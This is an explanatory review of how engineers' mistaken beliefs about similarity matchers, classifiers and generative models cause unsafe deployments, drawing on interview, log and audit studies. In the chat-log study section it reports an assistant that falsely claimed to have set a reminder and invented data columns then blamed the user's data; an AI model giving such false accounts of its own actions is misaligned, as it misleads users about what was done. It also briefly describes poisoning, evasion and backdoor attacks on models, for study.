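# How practitioners' mistaken mental models of AI components lead to unsafe deployments

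## What do similarity matchers, classifiers and generative models each do?

A mental model is a person's working idea of how a system behaves, which they use to predict what it will do and decide how to use it. Practitioners, meaning anyone who builds, integrates, configures or deploys an artificial intelligence (AI) component, depend on mental models because they often work with components that someone else trained. For example, an integrator (a practitioner who builds other people's components into a larger system) may connect one company's text-comparison service to another company's language model. The integrator's beliefs about what each part computes shape how the product uses the results. A wrong belief can make the product unsafe even when every part works as its maker intended.

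Practitioners sometimes confuse AI components that look alike from the outside. A similarity matcher scores how close two items are. A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of labels. A generative model produces new text, images or audio, and people often use its output, such as a transcript, summary or answer, as a reading of some input. Each can take in a customer's message and return something that looks like a verdict on it, often with a number between 0 and 1. Treating one kind of verdict as another can lead to misdeployment, which means using a component in a way that its design or testing does not support.

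### Mental models and folk theories

Home heating is a simple case of a mental model changing how people use a device. In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) studied how Americans think their thermostats work and called their ideas folk theories. They are "folk" because a social group shares them and picks them up from everyday experience or other people, and "theories" because they use abstractions that cover many similar situations, enable predictions and guide behaviour. Specialists, by contrast, learn institutionalised theories from scientific literature or controlled experiments.

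Kempton found two folk theories of the thermostat. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on and off to hold it steady. The furnace runs at one speed, so a higher setting only makes it run for longer. In the valve theory, the dial works like a tap, and a higher setting sends out more heat per minute. The feedback theory is much closer to how the thermostat works. Someone who holds it and comes home to a cold house will set the temperature they want and wait, while someone who holds the valve theory will turn the dial well past that temperature and turn it down later. One of Kempton's informants, a well-educated man in his thirties whom he calls Bill, compared the dial to a car's gas pedal and described doing this. Bill also thought that occupants keep a house at an even temperature by balancing the heat coming in against the heat leaking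 out, which would give them reason to keep adjusting the dial.

Kempton picked two houses from the thermostat records of 26 New Jersey townhouses to illustrate patterns that he linked to the two theories. In one house, the setting changed mainly when the day's activities changed, in the morning, at noon and in the evening. In the other, it changed at least hourly whenever anyone seemed to be awake. Kempton attributed the second pattern to a valve theory, but he had interviewed neither household, and he conceded that a domestic quarrel over the temperature could produce the same pattern. His estimate that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory also came from small samples: 12 informants of his own, the residents of 38 houses in Wales and 43 college students in Massachusetts. A later study, *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* (Aragon,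 James and Gauthier, 2022), gives some support to the general picture. It tracked radiator settings in 47 flats for a year. About half the households behaved as the feedback theory would predict, a quarter hardly touched the controls, and the rest followed strategies of their own that suggested a poor grasp of how the controls worked. Like Kempton, the researchers inferred the mental models from behaviour.

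A false theory can still be useful. The valve theory correctly predicts that turning the heat down at night saves fuel, though for the wrong reason. One informant's husband, reasoning from the more accurate feedback theory, wrongly insisted that reheating the house would use up whatever the lower setting had saved. Folk theories are also hard to change. When questioned, Bill worked out a partial feedback theory himself, but seven months later he told Kempton that he had forgotten it and had probably gone back to his old habits.

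People with technical training can hold folk theories too. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) uses "folk" to describe a way of explaining, not the speaker's sophistication, so a researcher can hold an informal account alongside a technical one. Software engineers also pass informal beliefs along. *Folklore in Software Engineering* (Enoiu, Malm and Gay, 2026) reports a literature review and interviews with 12 practitioners in Sweden about the stories, rules of thumb and myths of their trade, including the persistent belief that some developers are ten times as productive as others. The study does not deal specifically with beliefs about AI components, but it makes it plausible that such beliefs could spread the same way.

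### Similarity matchers

A text matcher takes in two pieces of text, or one piece and a stored collection to compare it with. It first turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text so that similar texts lie close together. It then computes how close two embeddings are, most often with cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b})=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

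The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom line divides out the lengths of the lists, so that only their directions count. The result is 1 when the embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Embeddings*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, give an example in which each word's list records how often "pie", "data" and "computer" occur near it in Wikipedia. "Information" and "digital" score 0.996, and "information" and "cherry" score 0.018. It is usually the integrator who then picks a threshold, the score above which the system acts as if the answer were yes.

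Suppose an online shop receives the message "Please do not cancel my order" and compares it with a stored request, "Please cancel my order". A very crude embedding has one entry for each of the six words, set to 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. The message becomes (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1), the stored request becomes (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1), and their cosine similarity is 4 ÷ (√6 × √4), or about 0.82. A customer who writes "I want to keep what I bought" is asking for the same thing as the first customer, but the two messages have no words in common, so their cosine similarity is 0.

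Learned embeddings handle paraphrase far better than this, because training gives similar numbers to words that appear in similar contexts. This can also give opposites similar numbers, since people write about cancelling an order and keeping one in much the same contexts. A learned embedding might give the two messages a similarity score of 0.93. That figure is invented, but real ones can be higher. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a single example, from a single embedding model, in which a long sentence about grant funding scored 0.96 against a copy with "very well" added, and 0.98 when one of the sentences was negated. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, found the same weakness in a deployed safety check, which scored "withhold the study drug" and "administer the study drug" at 0.96.

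A cosine score is not a probability, so a score of 0.93 does not mean that 93% of such pairs agree. Jurafsky and Martin write that the dot product, the numerator of the cosine formula, "is not a probability, it's just a number", and dividing it by the vectors' lengths does not make it one. The score also doesn't show how two items are alike. Coffee and a cup are related but not similar, and an embedding may capture either relatedness or similarity, depending on how its developers trained it. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, researchers trained embeddings on the two words either side of each word, and the nearest neighbours of "Hogwarts", the school in the Harry Potter books, were other fictional schools. When they used five words either side, the nearest neighbours were "Dumbledore" and "Malfoy", characters from the same books.

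The matcher is still useful for some tasks. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) distinguishes search tasks that need only relevant content from those that must accept a text only if it expresses the same proposition. In the second kind, a "not", a swapped subject and object, or an adjective moved to another noun should change the answer, yet the matcher decides from one number computed from two lists. Placing both messages close to the shop's help page on cancellations is useful for finding that page, but relying on the same closeness to decide whether to cancel is dangerous.

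### Classifiers

A classifier takes in one item and returns a label from a list that its developers fixed in advance. To build one, they usually collect examples, attach the correct label to each, and run a training procedure that adjusts the classifier's internal weights until its outputs come as near as possible to those labels. In the simple design that Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, describe, the classifier turns a new input into a list of features, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, once for every label. That yields one raw score, *z*, per label. A function called softmax then turns the raw scores of all *K* labels into positive numbers that sum to 1:

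$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}}$$

The textbook's example has six labels with raw scores of 0.6, 1.1, −1.5, 1.2, 3.2 and −1.1. These become probabilities of 0.05, 0.09, 0.01, 0.10, 0.74 and 0.01, so the classifier picks the fifth label. With two labels, the usual rule is to answer yes if the probability of yes, *p*, is above 0.5. A deployer can set a stricter threshold *t* and let the system act only if *p* > *t*.

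Suppose the shop's classifier has four labels: "cancel order", "track order", "return item" and "change address". For "Please do not cancel my order", it computes raw scores of 4.3, 1.1, 0.6 and −0.3, which softmax converts to 0.93, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01. If the shop cancels automatically when "cancel order" scores above 0.9, the customer loses the order. Part of the problem is that no label fits what this customer wants. Better training might lower the score for "cancel order", but the classifier would still have to return one of four wrong labels unless its developers had added a "none of these" label or let it abstain.

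The figure depends heavily on that list. If a fifth label, "keep order", is added with a raw score of 5.0 and the other scores stay the same, "cancel order" drops from 0.93 to 0.32 and "keep order" gets 0.65, although the message and its raw score for cancellation haven't changed. The overall level of the scores also has no effect on softmax's output. Subtracting 10 from each of the original four scores still gives 0.93, so an input that fits none of the labels can produce the same high figure as one that fits a label well.

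A classifier's score is closer to a probability than a cosine is, because training pushes the score towards the right answers on labelled examples. But a score of 0.93 means the classifier is right 93 times in 100 only if it is calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often it is right. Someone has to check calibration on cases like those the system will handle in use, where the base rate (how common the target is among the cases examined) may differ from that in the test data.

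### Generative models

A text-generating model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its input is all the text so far. Its output at each step, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Introduction*, explain, is a probability for every token that could come next. To turn these predictions into writing, the software draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, until it draws a token that marks the end. In symbols, with *w* for tokens and **u** for the model's raw scores:

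$$w_i\sim p(w\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})=\mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{u}/\tau)$$

The sign ∼ means "drawn at random from". The Greek letter tau is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can change. The textbook's chapter *Large Language Models* shows how temperature affects the choice of the next word after "So long and thanks for", using a toy vocabulary of four words. With the same trained model and phrase, the word "all" has a probability of 0.44 at a temperature of 1, 0.59 at 0.5, and 0.95 at 0.1. As the temperature nears zero, the software in effect always picks the most likely token, and the text becomes predictable and often repetitive.

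Answering questions is a by-product of this procedure. Developers train the model to predict the next token in enormous collections of text, then train it on instructions paired with suitable responses and on people's preferences between responses. After "Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'?" the most likely continuation is "Charles", and after that "Darwin". The answer is correct because training made the correct continuation probable, not because the sampling step itself looks anything up.

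For the shop, the integrator might put the customer's message in a prompt and ask the model for a one-line interpretation. The model might produce "The customer wants to keep the order." A current model will very probably handle the negation correctly, and it interprets this message much better than the matcher or the four-label classifier. Its typical errors are different, such as stating details that have no source. Asked for a reply to the customer, it might produce "Your order is safe and will arrive on Tuesday." If no delivery date was in the prompt or in any record the system consulted, "Tuesday" is only a plausible continuation, but it reads exactly like a date that was looked up.

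Suppose that, in the one-line reading, the token "keep" had a probability of 0.93 and "cancel" had 0.07. Those figures describe what might come next at one point in one text. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the 0.93 to 0.99, and doubling it to 2 lowers the 0.93 to 0.78. If the prompt asks the model to state its confidence and the reply includes "0.93", that number is itself generated text, and the procedure doesn't guarantee that it matches a rate of success. Lin adds that the model has learned a distribution of possible outputs, and any one output is a single sample from it. This matters for testing, because an integrator who tries a prompt once and likes the result has seen only one sample.

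The shop could therefore log the same figure from all three components and be recording unrelated quantities.

| Component | What 0.93 measures | What can change it while the message stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity matcher | Cosine of the angle between the embeddings of two messages | A different embedding model |
| Classifier | Share that "cancel order" takes among the listed labels | A different list of labels |
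| Generative model | Probability of the token "keep" at one point in a text | The temperature, or the words that came before |

### Products that chain the components together

The three kinds of component overlap more in their mathematics than the table suggests. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a classifier's weights for each label act as a kind of template, so the classifier in effect picks the label whose template the input most resembles. They also describe next-word prediction as classification with the entire vocabulary as the list of labels. A developer can also ask a language model to name a category. The result looks like a classifier's output, but it can contain a label that isn't on the developer's list unless the software restricts the choice. For deployment, the important facts are what a component's number compares and what the developers trained and tested the component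 to do, even though an engineer who knows about these overlaps can reasonably think of the components as variations on one machine.

Commercial products then combine several components. In a retrieval system, a matcher compares the user's question with a store of passages, the software copies the closest passages into a prompt, and a generative model writes an answer from them. In the deployed products Lin describes, the language model works alongside instructions, filters, search tools and stored records. Lin also cites a test of current factual knowledge in which adding retrieval raised the accuracy of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, by 33% to 49% without changing the model.

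Suppose the shop runs such a chain, and the customer who wrote "Please do not cancel my order" receives the reply "We have cancelled your order." The matcher may have scored the message as close enough to an earlier one to send a stored answer. The classifier may have routed it to the cancellation desk. The retrieval step may have fetched only the page on how cancellations work, or the generative model may have written a false sentence from good material. The customer sees the same reply in every case, and an integrator who bought the chain as one service may see nothing more. The matcher needs a stricter test for reusing answers, the classifier a longer list of labels, the retrieval step better passages, and the generative model a check of its reply against the order record. An integrator who blames the language model for every wrong sentence will rewrite the prompt, which does nothing if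 the fault was a threshold two steps earlier.

In the example, an integrator believes that a high cosine similarity means two messages ask for the same thing, so they let the software cancel an order whenever a message scores above 0.9 against a stored cancellation request. A customer then asks the shop not to cancel, the message scores 0.93, and the software cancels the order. The mistaken belief led to a design decision, which led to a failure in use. Lin describes a similar sequence for language models, in which a misconception blurs a technical distinction and a mistake in evaluation, design or policy follows. This is a conceptual argument, and Lin collected no new data to test it.

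Each link needs its own evidence. Interviews or tests with practitioners can show what they believe, code and settings can show what they built, and incident records can show what went wrong. A failure alone proves little about the belief, because an integrator may know exactly what cosine similarity measures and use the threshold anyway because it takes little work or a deadline is near. A false belief may also do no damage, as with the valve theorists who turned their heating down at night. Kempton had interviews from some houses and thermostat records from others, and had to guess at the connection. Someone investigating a failed AI deployment often has to guess too, because they have a record of what the system did but not of what its builders thought it was doing.

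## What mistaken beliefs have studies found among engineers and integrators?

A limited search found no study that tests whether practitioners confuse similarity matchers, classifiers and generative models with one another. Researchers have studied related mistakes by interviewing practitioners about their own projects, watching them assess a faulty model, and reading logs of what people asked a chat assistant to do. Some of the largest samples are of students or anonymous users, who may not build or deploy AI systems.

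### Attacks on models taken for ordinary break-ins

The most direct study of practitioners' mental models is about security. For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) interviewed 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 employees. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit how a model learns and predicts. In evasion, the attacker alters an input so the model gets it wrong. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data. In membership inference, the attacker uses the model's outputs to work out whether a particular record was in that data. Attackers can often do these things without breaking into a computer, by sending inputs or data that the system accepts from anyone.

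Each interview took about 40 minutes. The participants described one of their projects, drew its pipeline (the steps from raw data to a working model) on a digital whiteboard, and discussed what could threaten it. The interviewers then described specific attacks and asked how each attack would apply to that project. They gave the knowledge test last so that it would not influence the participants' earlier answers. Of the 14 participants who returned a background questionnaire, nine had doctorates and 12 had attended lectures or seminars on machine learning.

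Participants often began by describing an attack on a model but ended up describing a conventional break-in. One said an attacker attempting evasion would have to know "which keys we use". Another thought membership inference would require someone to log in to the company's computers. A third thought an attacker would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure to poison the data, although poisoned data could arrive in a user's ordinary upload. Someone with this belief might guard passwords carefully and leave uploads unchecked, but Bieringer and colleagues did not examine whether any participant's system had that weakness.

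The participants treated the two kinds of security differently. Thirteen mentioned conventional defences such as passwords or encryption. Eight mentioned measures that make attacks on models harder, but they often used them for another reason. For example, they retrained a model to improve its accuracy. Seven doubted that a real attacker would have the motive or the ability to attack their models. That doubt may have been reasonable, since Bieringer and colleagues concede that harmful attacks of this kind may still have been rare. However, one participant reported criminals committing partly automated fraud by exploiting gaps in AI systems.

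In one respect the practitioners had a fuller picture than the researchers who study these attacks, whose papers usually examine a single model in isolation. Six of the 15 participants described several uses of machine learning, or several pipelines, within one project, and five placed their classifier inside a larger system. This broad view helps in tracing an error through a chain of components like the online shop's, but someone can know a product's parts without knowing what each one computes. It even seemed to make it harder for some participants to describe a threat precisely. One said only that threats were "everywhere", internal and external.

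Participants' training did not reliably predict what they understood. One who reported no education in security correctly explained how an outsider could copy a model by sending it 100,000 images and collecting the results. Another, who reported a strong background in attacks on machine learning, associated poisoning with neural networks in particular, although it can affect other models.

### Chat assistants taken for browsers, calculators and interpreters

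In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025, expanded in 2026), O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues looked for mistaken beliefs in what people typed to a chatbot. They used WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 with a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The chatbot could not browse the web, run code, make images or remember earlier conversations. Because its configuration is public, the researchers knew when a user had asked for something it could not do.

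Their codebook, the list of categories with rules for applying them, began at a workshop in November 2024, where about 45 software engineering researchers pooled the confusions they had seen. Two team members then read 500 randomly chosen conversations about Python programming and settled on 11 categories. Three colleagues applied these to 29 conversations, and agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.52. (Kappa is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when agreement is no better than chance.) Casual language was one of the main problems. A user who asks whether a program "works" may believe the assistant can run it, or may just want an opinion. The team dropped that category and two others, and wrote rules about what to exclude from the remaining eight. On 30 new conversations, three annotators reached a kappa of 0.62, which rose to 0.72 after they discussed their disagreements and revised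 the rules.

Language models then searched 11,429 Python conversations for possible cases, and at least one person reviewed every conversation they flagged. After the team removed duplicates and conversations in other languages, 754 remained, of which 450 contained at least one potential misconception. In 221 of them, the user expected the assistant to read a web page or access another online resource. In 85 the user treated it as a calculator, in 84 they asked it to run code, and in 62 they asked for an image or something else that wasn't text. In eight the user assumed the assistant remembered an earlier session, in seven that it could access their computer, and in six that its knowledge of software libraries was up to date. In five the user typed a command such as "clear" to reset the chat. These are minimum counts, since the screening models may have missed cases, and they do not show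 how common each belief is among programmers.

The assistant often gave users little reason to change their minds. One user asked for a program to read a weather dataset from a web address. The assistant invented some of the column names, and when the program crashed, the assistant told the user to check the data. Another user asked for a reminder to call someone in two days, and the assistant replied that it had set one. Only 31% of the 450 conversations contained an explicit refusal. The rate was 63% when users wanted images or other non-text output, which a text-only system can't easily fake, but 25% when they wanted the assistant to use the web.

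O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether people repeated their requests, using internet addresses as a rough stand-in for people. Requests for web access came from 144 addresses, 26 of which sent them in more than one conversation. Requests for non-text output came from 62 addresses, none of which sent them in more than one conversation. People may learn from a failure when they can see it, or those whose requests visibly failed may have stopped using the chatbot. The logs are not enough to separate the two explanations.

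### Beliefs about one tool and beliefs about all language models

After the workshop, O'Brien and colleagues divided the confusions into beliefs about a particular tool and beliefs about language models in general. The first group includes "This assistant can search the web", which may be right or wrong depending on how the assistant is set up. The second group includes the beliefs that a model's explanation of its own code accurately describes how it produced that code, and that giving a model more information always improves the result. The researchers drew both lists of candidate confusions from the literature, the workshop and their own experience, and did not measure how many people hold each belief.

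Nearly all the categories the researchers went on to count concern a particular tool. The main exception is treating the model as a calculator, which they link to a belief about how language models in general arrive at correct answers. Such general beliefs are harder to find in logs. For instance, few users repeated a prompt, so the researchers could not see whether a different answer would surprise users.

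Beliefs about a tool also go out of date. OpenAI gave GPT-4 a Python interpreter in 2023, first as an option for paying customers and later by default, and many current assistants can browse and run code. Several of the most common requests in the logs would now be sensible. But an integrator used to a consumer assistant that searches the web could connect the bare model to a company's product and expect it to search there too. This risk is an inference, since nobody in the study was known to be integrating anything.

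Lin's taxonomy describes six misconceptions about AI components as a class, and is a conceptual argument rather than a measurement. Each misconception is partly true but blurs a distinction, such as the one between a model's training objective and the finished product.

| Misconception | What is true in it | Mistake it can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Language models are just autocomplete | Their basic training is to predict the next token | Ignoring what a product can do with tools and search |
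| They give the average of the internet | They learn a distribution from a huge body of text | Treating bland output as inevitable, when settings and prompts affect it |
| They only repeat memorised training data | They sometimes reproduce passages word for word | Treating every output as a copy |
| They remember everything about a user, or nothing | The weights stay fixed in use, but a product may store records separately | Relying on memory that isn't there, or overlooking data that is |
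| Fine-tuning is a removable filter on a neutral core | Some products do have separate filters | Assuming that safety training is free of side effects and easy to undo |
| They think like humans, or understand nothing | They perform many tasks well without human-like minds | Trusting fluent text as a sign of belief, or dismissing real abilities |

Lin applied the taxonomy to the AI policies of academic publishers and psychology associations, and found wording that illustrates every misconception except the one about fine-tuning. But policy wording is weak evidence of what its writers believe, and some of it is true as written, such as a warning that a model may reproduce substantial text from other sources. The sixth misconception is harder to call an error than the others because people still disagree about what it would take for a language model to understand something, a question Lin doesn't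 claim to settle.

There is some evidence that people think a system is looking up an answer when it is composing one. O'Brien and colleagues cite a study by Brachman and colleagues in which users of a chat assistant commonly expected it to follow fixed rules or look things up in a database. They also cite work on beginning programmers who pictured a code-writing model as a kind of database, which can't explain why the same prompt produces different programs. In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026), students explained why language models sometimes produce incorrect or nonsensical text. Before a lesson in which they trained a small model, their answers contained 37 mentions of misconceptions, such as a failed web search or a bad translation from English into Finnish. These findings are the closest to the confusion between matchers and generative models, since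 a search engine is often built around a matcher, but none of them comes from people who were choosing components for a product.

### Classifier results taken at face value

In *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) asked 18 data scientists and engineers, each with at least three years' experience, to decide whether a classifier was ready to deploy and explain how they would check. In the imaginary scenario, an intern had built the classifier to tell blind people which room of a home they were in, choosing from five labels. The participants saw its accuracy, a table of which rooms it mixed up, and sample images.

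The researchers had built problems into the scenario. The training pictures came from the web and showed stylish, well-lit rooms, whereas blind users would photograph ordinary rooms with ordinary cameras. Some objects were also tied to one type of room. Televisions, for example, appeared only in the training pictures of living rooms. A model can learn to identify living rooms by their televisions and still score well on test pictures from the same source.

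Most participants concentrated on the errors they could see. Only two of the 18, both with long experience of computer vision, worried that conditions in real use would differ from those in the training pictures. Some did not know, or did not recall, that a model can get the right answer by relying on irrelevant features. Others knew this and didn't mind. One said that at 99.9% accuracy he no longer checked which parts of an image the model was using. Skipping that check may be sensible if the test pictures represent real use, but in this scenario they did not. Some less experienced participants also assumed that better data would fix every fault, although the model's settings might need to change too.

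A few of the experts used the classifier's confidence to judge how serious a mistake was. One was content with a wrong answer if the model had given 60% to "dining room" and 39% to "kitchen". The scores don't justify that judgment unless someone has checked the classifier's calibration. A blind user standing in a kitchen hears the same wrong answer, "dining room", whether the score was 60% or 99%, unless the product also reports the score.

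Mike and Hazzan (2022), in *Base rate neglect in computer science education*, found a related mistake among students on an introductory machine learning course. About a third misjudged an algorithm's performance because they neglected the base rate. The students came from varied backgrounds, including computer science, engineering and the social sciences, and some were computer science teachers. Suppose a shop receives 10,000 orders, of which 100 are fraudulent, and its classifier catches 95 of the frauds but wrongly flags 5% of the honest orders. Since 5% of 9,900 is 495, only 95 of the 590 flagged orders, or 16%, are fraudulent. A shop that cancelled every flagged order would therefore cancel mostly honest ones, even though the classifier's detection and error rates sound good.

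Other student errors concern what a technique does. For a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Discovering the misconceptions that influence learning of Machine Learning*, Angelescu (2022) interviewed 18 students who had taken the university's machine learning course. Eleven described principal component analysis as a method that keeps the important features of a dataset and discards the rest. That is a different kind of method; principal component analysis combines the features into a smaller set of new ones. The course may have taught them this error, because its material described the method as choosing "only the good distinctive features". *Machine Learning Students Overfit to Overfitting* (2022) adds examples of students who think a model either overfits (learns its training examples too closely to handle new ones) or doesn't, when overfitting is a matter of degree.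 It doesn't report how common this belief is.

Integrators who buy ready-made classifiers as cloud services make mistakes that show up in their code. *Are Machine Learning Cloud APIs Used Correctly?* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) examined 360 open-source applications that used such services from Google or Amazon and found misuses in 70% of them. The count includes code that was merely slow or expensive, which a developer can write without holding a false belief. *A Comprehensive Multi-Vocal Empirical Study of ML Cloud Service Misuses* (2025) gives more direct evidence about beliefs because it also surveyed 50 practitioners. It catalogues 20 kinds of misuse, including misread sentiment scores, and often traces them to a poor understanding of what the services do.

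### Which component is mistaken for which

Sorted by component, the findings are lopsided. Most are about generative models, and the clearest counts come from people whose jobs are unknown.

| Component or result | What people took it for | Who they were | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative model without web access | A browser or search engine | Anonymous chat users | 221 conversations in O'Brien and colleagues |
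| Generative model without tools | A calculator, or a program that runs code | Anonymous chat users | 85 and 84 conversations in O'Brien and colleagues |
| Classifier's confidence | A measure of how serious an error is | A few experienced practitioners | Interviews by Balayn and colleagues |
| Classifier's performance | Something they could judge without the base rate | About a third of students on one course | Mike and Hazzan |
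| Similarity score | Not studied | None | No study found |

The empty last row matters because an integrator usually sets a matcher's threshold, and the error in the shop example, reading a high cosine as agreement, happens at that step. Engineers may well make this mistake, but so far the evidence consists of systems that behave as if someone had made it.

### How well the methods reveal a belief

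Interviews with 15 or 18 people can show that a belief exists, but not how common it is. Bieringer and colleagues stopped after 15 because the later interviews raised no new topics. They also approached two large multinationals, which refused after internal risk assessments, so the study doesn't cover such firms, which may have specialist security teams. The questions can also cause confusion. One participant took "backdoor" to mean a malicious software library, when the interviewers meant a pattern that makes a model give an answer the attacker has chosen. The word has both meanings, so the question may simply have been ambiguous.

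Asking people directly what they don't understand works badly. When Angelescu asked the 18 students, none could name a topic. Their misunderstandings appeared only when she went through the syllabus and asked them to explain each part. Setting a task, as Balayn and colleagues did, avoids relying on self-knowledge, but participants may know about a problem and still not mention it. Three quarters of their participants with moderate or long experience of computer vision discussed looking for hidden faults only after a prompt. These people seem to have known about such faults but not thought of them, so a checklist might help them more than a lesson.

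Chat logs show what people do when no researcher is asking questions, but not why they do it. A user who asks a text-only chatbot for a picture may be testing it. O'Brien and colleagues flagged 79 of the 450 conversations as possible coursework, where a student may have pasted in the whole assignment without considering which parts the assistant could do. For this reason, they call their findings potential misconceptions. High agreement between coders doesn't solve the problem, because two coders can read a prompt the same way and both be wrong about what its writer believed.

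A better test of the three-way confusion would ask practitioners for predictions. A researcher could show integrators a score of 0.93 from a matcher, a classifier and a generative model, and ask what would happen to each if someone added a label, changed the temperature or put "not" into the message. Wrong predictions would reveal a wrong mental model more directly than a loosely worded prompt does. If the researcher also looked at the thresholds these integrators had set in their own products, the study could connect a belief to a design decision, which none of the studies here did.

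## What happens when a text similarity score decides whether two texts agree?

Most of the evidence on similarity scores comes from systems that act on them. In a well-documented early case, office scanners compared pictures of characters rather than embeddings of text.

### Scanners that swapped digits

In July 2013, a Xerox scanner produced a construction plan on which a room labelled 22 square metres stood next to a much larger one labelled 14. *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* describes how this led Kriesel to other errors. In a cost table scanned some weeks earlier, a 65 had become an 85, which stood out only because the figures in such tables usually rise down the column. The wrong digits looked as clean as the rest of the page. Character recognition was switched off, so the errors were in the stored image of the page itself.

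The cause was compression software that saved space by cutting each page into small patches, often single characters, and grouping the patches that looked alike. It stored one patch from each group and used it in place of the others. If a small 6 landed in a group of 8s, the file showed an 8. The image format, JBIG2, also allows a lossless method that stores the differences between each original patch and its replacement, but Kriesel thinks Xerox left that step out. People assumed the scan was an exact copy of the page, but parts of it were only close matches.

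According to Kriesel, Xerox's support staff did not know that the machines could substitute characters, and were amazed when they saw it happen. Others at Xerox did know, and Dastin, a vice president, told a customer in *Update on Scanning Issue* that the user guides and the devices themselves warned of it. Xerox had intended the high-compression mode for jobs such as storing many low-quality images for quick reference, where a wrong character does little harm. But the setting was called "normal", and someone at the company where Kriesel first saw the errors had apparently chosen it. In *Conference call with Xerox*, Kriesel argues that a user could easily decide that "normal" was good enough and overlook the small warning.

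Mistaken beliefs explain only part of the case. On 7 August, Dastin told customers that they would see no substitutions at the factory default settings, which used less compression. Kriesel then reproduced the errors at those settings, and on 11 August Dastin attributed them to a software bug. A customer who understood the compression and chose the default could still have received wrong digits. Xerox (2013) said in a question-and-answer sheet that the problem affected only scanning to digital files, not printing, copying or traditional faxing. The patch it then released for hundreds of thousands of machines removed the pattern matching.

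### Cosine cutoffs in software

Some text systems reuse close matches on purpose. A semantic cache sits in front of a language model and stores earlier questions with their answers. When a new question arrives, the software computes its embedding and finds the stored question with the highest cosine similarity. If the similarity reaches a fixed threshold, the user gets the stored answer and the language model never runs. Otherwise, the model writes a new answer, which the cache can also store.

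Reusing cached answers for similar queries appeals to practitioners because it lowers cost and speeds up replies. In *MeanCache*, Gill, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined more than 27,000 ChatGPT queries from 20 regular users and found that 31% closely resembled an earlier query by the same person. They concluded that a cache could avoid up to a third of the cost. But a script picked out the similar queries, so the 31% measures resemblance, not how often the earlier answer would have been right. Gill and colleagues recognised that the same words can need different answers in different conversations. For example, "How do I cancel it?" may refer to an order or a subscription. Their cache therefore also compares the preceding conversation, using a second cosine similarity score and a second threshold.

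Programmers use the same design to grade answers, remove duplicate documents and check that a rewritten instruction still means the same thing. Face matching systems also apply cutoffs to similarity scores. In the August 2026 audit that produced the study-drug example, Frias looked up the defaults in software for building AI agents. LlamaIndex and LangChain are widely used libraries for connecting language models to documents and tools.

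| Component | Cosine cutoff | What the result decides |
|---|---|---|
| Answer evaluator in LlamaIndex | 0.8 | Whether an answer is correct |
| Redundancy filter in LangChain | 0.95 | Whether one document repeats another |
| Setting in a semantic cache | 0.8 | Whether to reuse a stored answer |
| Guard in one deployed agent system | 0.60 | Whether a rewritten instruction still means the same |

Frias also searched public code for similar checks. The search returned 36 candidates. Frias opened 11 of them and confirmed nine, with cutoffs from 0.30 to 0.95. One automatically merged two records at the 0.95 cutoff. The results show that the design exists in several places, but not how common it is, because the search did not use a defined sample of projects.

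### A test with reversed meanings

These checks are hard to test because how much the wording changes usually depends on whether the meaning changes. People reverse an instruction by adding or swapping a word, but they replace most of the words when they restate it faithfully. In Frias's texts, a natural reversal and its original shared about 72% of the distinct words found in either text, while a full restatement and its original shared about 6%. A test built from such pairs can't show whether an encoder (the model that turns text into embeddings) responds to the meaning or the words.

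Frias therefore wrote four variants of each original, which separated the two. For the shop's stored request, "Please cancel my order", they might be:

| | Similar wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | "Please cancel my order now" | "I no longer want what I bought" |
| Opposite decision | "Please do not cancel my order" | "I want to keep what I bought" |

Frias ran 80 pairs of texts, covering two tasks, through nine encoder configurations. In all nine, a pair with similar wording scored higher than a pair with different wording at least 97.5% of the time. The encoders did much worse on meaning. When the amount of shared wording was held constant, a pair that agreed scored higher than a pair that disagreed between 44% and 82% of the time, depending on the encoder and the task, compared with 50% for guessing.

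Frias instead compared texts that reversed a statement in similar words with texts that agreed with it in different words, as happens in natural writing. The similarity scores did far worse than guessing. In 13 of 18 comparisons, every reversal scored higher than every agreement. Part of this result came from the choice of pairs, and embeddings can represent negation to some extent. When the wording was matched, the two best encoders ranked a paraphrase above a full reversal 79% to 90% of the time. But a deployed check receives natural writing, where the comparison is harder.

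The cutoffs performed poorly. Frias tested five cutoffs found in real software and averaged the share of agreeing pairs accepted and the share of disagreeing pairs rejected. The median result was 52.5% and the best was 70%, compared with 50% for a check that accepts everything. At its default cutoff, the LlamaIndex evaluator accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers, depending on the encoder. In 20% to 90% of cases, the LangChain filter dropped the document that disagreed, which could leave a user with only one of two conflicting sources.

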